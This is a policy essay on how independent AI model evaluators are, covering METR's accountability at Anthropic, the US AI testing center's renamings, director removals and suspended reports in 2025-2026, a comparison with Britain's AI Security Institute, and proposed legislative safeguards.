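The auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture's position is clearly similar, since it evaluates Anthropic and also does business with it. A pooled fund would end direct payment for evaluation but not the consulting business, so it would also need to reject assessors that sell the products of the company they evaluate.

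The contributions that Koivula and Tlaie suggest may be too small. If Anthropic spends $1 billion with Accenture over five years, it will average $200 million a year, four times the top of their proposed range for a company. Some of this money may go to things other than evaluation, but companies could evidently afford a larger share than 0.05%.

Rotation also has drawbacks. METR's staff took eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, even though they had already reviewed several of the company's reports. A newcomer would need time to learn how Anthropic's records work, and might be easier to mislead in the meantime. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the same three or four organizations could end up taking turns. That would still help, because each would know that another would soon examine the same company and might notice what it had missed.

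Pooling protects an evaluator from one company's displeasure, but not from the whole industry's. If every contributor preferred gentle tests, the fund's managers would have little reason to pay for harsh ones. The Health Effects Institute avoided this by taking about half its money from a regulator, and a government contribution could do the same here. A company that could not choose its assessor might also give it less access, so the fund would need some way to make contributors open their records.

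### METR's missing principal

METR meets some of Guston's criteria for a boundary organization. Its estimate of how long a task AI agents can complete is a good boundary object, because researchers argue over how to measure it while bodies such as the UN panel use it to tell governments how fast AI is improving. METR also prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as tests showed their models becoming more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, which makes it something like a standardized package.

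METR works with many officials too. It belongs to a consortium run by an American standards agency and to California's cybersecurity task force. It is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, and its president testified to the US Senate in September. But Guston also requires distinct lines of accountability to science and to politics. METR has some accountability to science because researchers can criticize its published methods, though not evidence they cannot see. Its political principal is much harder to identify.

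The Senate can invite METR to testify but cannot tell it what to study. The AI Security Institute has more influence over METR because it gives METR money and could stop, but it is one of many donors. The European AI Office has the most influence of the three, since it has a contract with METR for technical help in assessing the danger of losing control of AI and can presumably decline to renew it if the help is poor. But METR says the contract supplies only a small part of its income, and the work is separate from the study at Anthropic.

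For that study, no public body could set the question, see the redacted evidence or reject a poor answer. Anthropic, the company under examination, had more power over the study than any other outsider, because it could end METR's access and remove evidence from the published version. METR therefore lacks the second line of accountability, and for now it is better described as an independent evaluator that works with a company's permission.

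A government could act as the missing principal without taking METR over. It could commission an assessment each year, require the company to open its records, and receive the full version in confidence. A few scientists with no ties to METR or the company could check the analysis under the same confidentiality, much as the Health Effects Institute rechecked the air pollution studies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the complete November report, which would achieve part of this, but only for one report. Anthropic says it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers, but that does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

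## Independence from the government of the day: the US testing center

A government acting as METR's missing principal would need staff who could read a confidential evaluation and judge its quality. The United States has such staff in a small office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress funds the office, and developers let its staff test some models before release. But the staff work for the president, who can change what he wants from them.

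### Three names

The Biden administration created the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its purpose was safety research, evaluation and standard-setting, according to EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki. Elizabeth Kelly was its first director, and Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in 2024 after the dispute described earlier. According to Longterm Wiki, another unofficial site, its first budget was $10 million and the administration requested $82.7 million for 2025. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

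Kelly left soon after President Trump took office, and NIST laid off 73 staff. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute's guidelines had always been voluntary. The center kept the job of writing guidelines and testing models by agreement with developers. When CIO Dive asked how the new body differed from the old one, the department did not immediately answer.

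Under its second name, the center published both evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and papers on how to analyse test results. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (Fortune, 2026). NIST's news pages carry reports on far fewer models, so the center was keeping most of its findings private even before officials restricted it.

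An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI, and by late October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NASA is also rewording its web pages, including the explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), so the center's latest name probably reflects a government-wide change of vocabulary rather than a decision about the center.

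NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current mission. Staff are to develop voluntary standards, test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. They must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. These last two tasks are advocacy, and an evaluator who has to promote American systems abroad has some reason to judge foreign ones harshly. An official in a third country would therefore want another laboratory to repeat the tests.

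### Losing directors and publications

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by November.

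McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that on June 2, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. A week later the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the US testing center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much of the work the public should see.

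A pause could have been sensible, because a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack may help attackers, and officials needed time to decide what to classify. But the restriction apparently continued after the government finished its framework for reviewing models, which it did by the order's deadline of 1 August. The White House also would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the framework.

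In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former officials who asked not to be named said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also said that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, but the story gives no example of this.

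The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. These points concern the administration's general seriousness and leave open whom the center's staff report to and why their findings are not public.

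The center still publishes some research, so "stopped publishing its research" is a little too strong. In July the center and its British counterpart published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The center has also published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. In October the company Scale released a test of chemistry risks produced through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

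Two weeks after the Associated Press story, the center published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February 2027. The minister considering a rule on biological misuse wanted to know about uplift. She can now read how the center thinks such a trial should work, but not what it found when it tested the leading American models. The assessments it has released since June are of Chinese models.

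Even those may leave things out. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI plan, the center was supposed to study both and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, and outsiders do not know which is true.

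### Which protections failed

Suppose a scientist at the center finds a serious flaw in an American model and officials tell her to keep it quiet. She may lose her job if she refuses, but she risks very little if she obeys. The research body in the earlier calculation could lose half its income by slanting a report towards one of its two sponsors. Nobody outside the administration can penalize the center for staying silent, and the officials who should punish bias are the ones who might ask for it.

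Guston's remedy is to make the organization answer to a scientific principal with real power, but the center has never had one. NIST's committee of outside advisers can only make recommendations. No academy approves the center's director or has the right to see its evaluations.

| Possible protection | Did the center have it? | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A place inside a respected standards agency | Yes | Staff were reportedly told to report informally to the White House |
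| Freedom to publish | By custom only | Officials reportedly suspended it in June |
| A director who is hard to remove | No | The White House removed one after four days |
| Tasks written into law | No | The president gave important testing work to other agencies |
| A scientific body able to object | No | Outside scientists could only complain |
| Congress's control of the budget | Yes | The money continued, but members had to ask for explanations by letter |

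NIST's reputation and the custom of publishing protected the center's independence until officials decided to bypass them. The center that Biden's officials built never had a legal mandate, job security for its director or a scientific principal, so its independence depended on the goodwill of their successors.

Congress could have been a second political principal. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center's research be published "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). Khanna, a Democrat, made a similar complaint seven weeks later. Dual accountability is supposed to produce this kind of monitoring from opposite sides. But a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, and cutting the center's budget would punish the center rather than the White House. The Office of Technology Assessment had a different weakness, since it answered only to Congress,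 which closed it.

### What the center gained from closeness

The center gets access that METR has to negotiate for. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

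These agreements are voluntary, but a company has good reason to sign one. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer that might need the government's permission will probably hesitate to refuse government testers, though it can refuse METR without much consequence.

However, the power to block a model belongs to the administration, and the center had little say in how the administration used it. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the Anthropic model's technical abilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The outcome depended much more on a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. This is an example of the problem described in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and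 Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), which said that openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

The center did not get the most sensitive work either, despite its closeness to the government. Its mission covers "unclassified evaluations". The June order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The center is supposed to coordinate with the intelligence agencies, and Budd wanted it to work with the NSA, but other agencies lead the classified work.

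Some people told the Associated Press that reporting to the White House could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and they may be right. A president's adviser who learns of a flaw can act on it within days. Confidential advice is not improper, and President Carter's science adviser also spoke to him in private. But legislators, hospitals that buy AI systems, and foreign governments without laboratories of their own need the center's findings too. If the center becomes a private adviser, they will need another public evaluator, and few organizations have comparable access.

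### The British institute

Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The British institute is much larger than the US center, with more than three times as many staff. According to the Associated Press, the US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts US funding at $15 million for 2026, because it counts part of a government loan spread over two years, and British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

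The UK institute has no obvious legal advantage over the American center. When Kyle renamed it, it was part of his department and had no statute of its own, and Transformer notes that it lacks direct regulatory powers. It is also at least as close to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

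Even so, the British institute's findings seem to reach a wider audience. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center, and the same is true of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable. However, companies choose what to publish, and the American center may have reported some flaws only to its own government. Transformer also credits the British institute with more influence on regulators and on the National Cyber Security Centre.

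So closeness to politicians cannot by itself explain what went wrong in Washington. The British institute also lacks a scientific principal, and it appears to keep publishing because ministers want it to. It survived the change of government in July 2024, but Labour had no objection to its work. Its record is evidence of political support, and would be stronger evidence of independence if a minister had tried to suppress a finding and failed.

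Working together may protect both institutes a little from political pressure. An American official who wanted to suppress the Kimi K3 results would also have had to persuade the British, who could have published on their own. Neither government had a reason to protect a Chinese company, so nobody has tested this safeguard on a San Francisco company's model.

Canada's institute still has "safety" in its name, but the network that links such bodies has dropped the word. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It still publishes advice on testing.

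### Whether a security mandate protected the center

The case for the narrower mandate is that it kept the center open. The Trump administration took office promising to remove barriers to AI and revoked several of Biden's orders within weeks. An office devoted to fairness and misinformation would have been an easy target, but few people in either party object to testing whether a model helps people make nerve gas. Budd defended the center largely because its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models, and he probably would not have written the same letter to defend research into biased hiring software.

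However, the mandate did nothing to protect the center's publications or its role in decisions, and may have made both harder to defend. Once officials treated advanced AI as a national security problem, they naturally turned to agencies with spies, classified networks and far more influence, and those agencies do not usually publish. A security mandate also provides a respectable reason to withhold almost any finding.

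Critics object that renaming a scientific body is political steering. In Britain it clearly was, since the government announced which subjects the institute would drop. But a government that pays for research is entitled to choose some of the questions, and this one did so publicly. University researchers can still study bias, and voters can complain that the institute doesn't. When officials withhold findings, people outside government can't object in the same way because they don't know what was withheld.

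The American dates also suggest that the names mattered less than the critics think and were a poor guide to the center's independence. The center kept the same name from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026, but in that time it lost two directors, officials suspended its reports on models, and other agencies took over part of its field.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" in the center's mission is more concerning than its name. Somebody has to look for a danger before anyone can demonstrate it, so the phrase could discourage useful research even though it sounds like a commitment to good evidence. If staff took it literally, they would neglect the possibility of losing control of future systems because there was little evidence for it, and that neglect would keep the evidence thin. Their advice on incidents during training suggests that they interpret the phrase more broadly, but a new director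 could interpret it strictly.

### What a law could add

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the center's current tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules allowed. A broader draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorize $100 million and have the center license private auditors of AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

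Transformer argues that writing the tasks into law would help insulate the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. The law would protect the center's existence better than its independence, because a president could let it carry out every task in the statute and still tell its staff not to share the results.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. A move might bring better computers or more expertise, but the same president would be in charge, and no one else would gain the right to object.

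A stronger bill would give the director a fixed term and require the president to explain any early removal to Congress. It would also require the center to publish each evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, except for passages that a named official had classified. The National Academy of Sciences could nominate a few scientists with security clearances to read the full versions. These scientists could tell Congress when a withheld report contradicted the administration's public statements, but they could not overrule the president or publish secrets.
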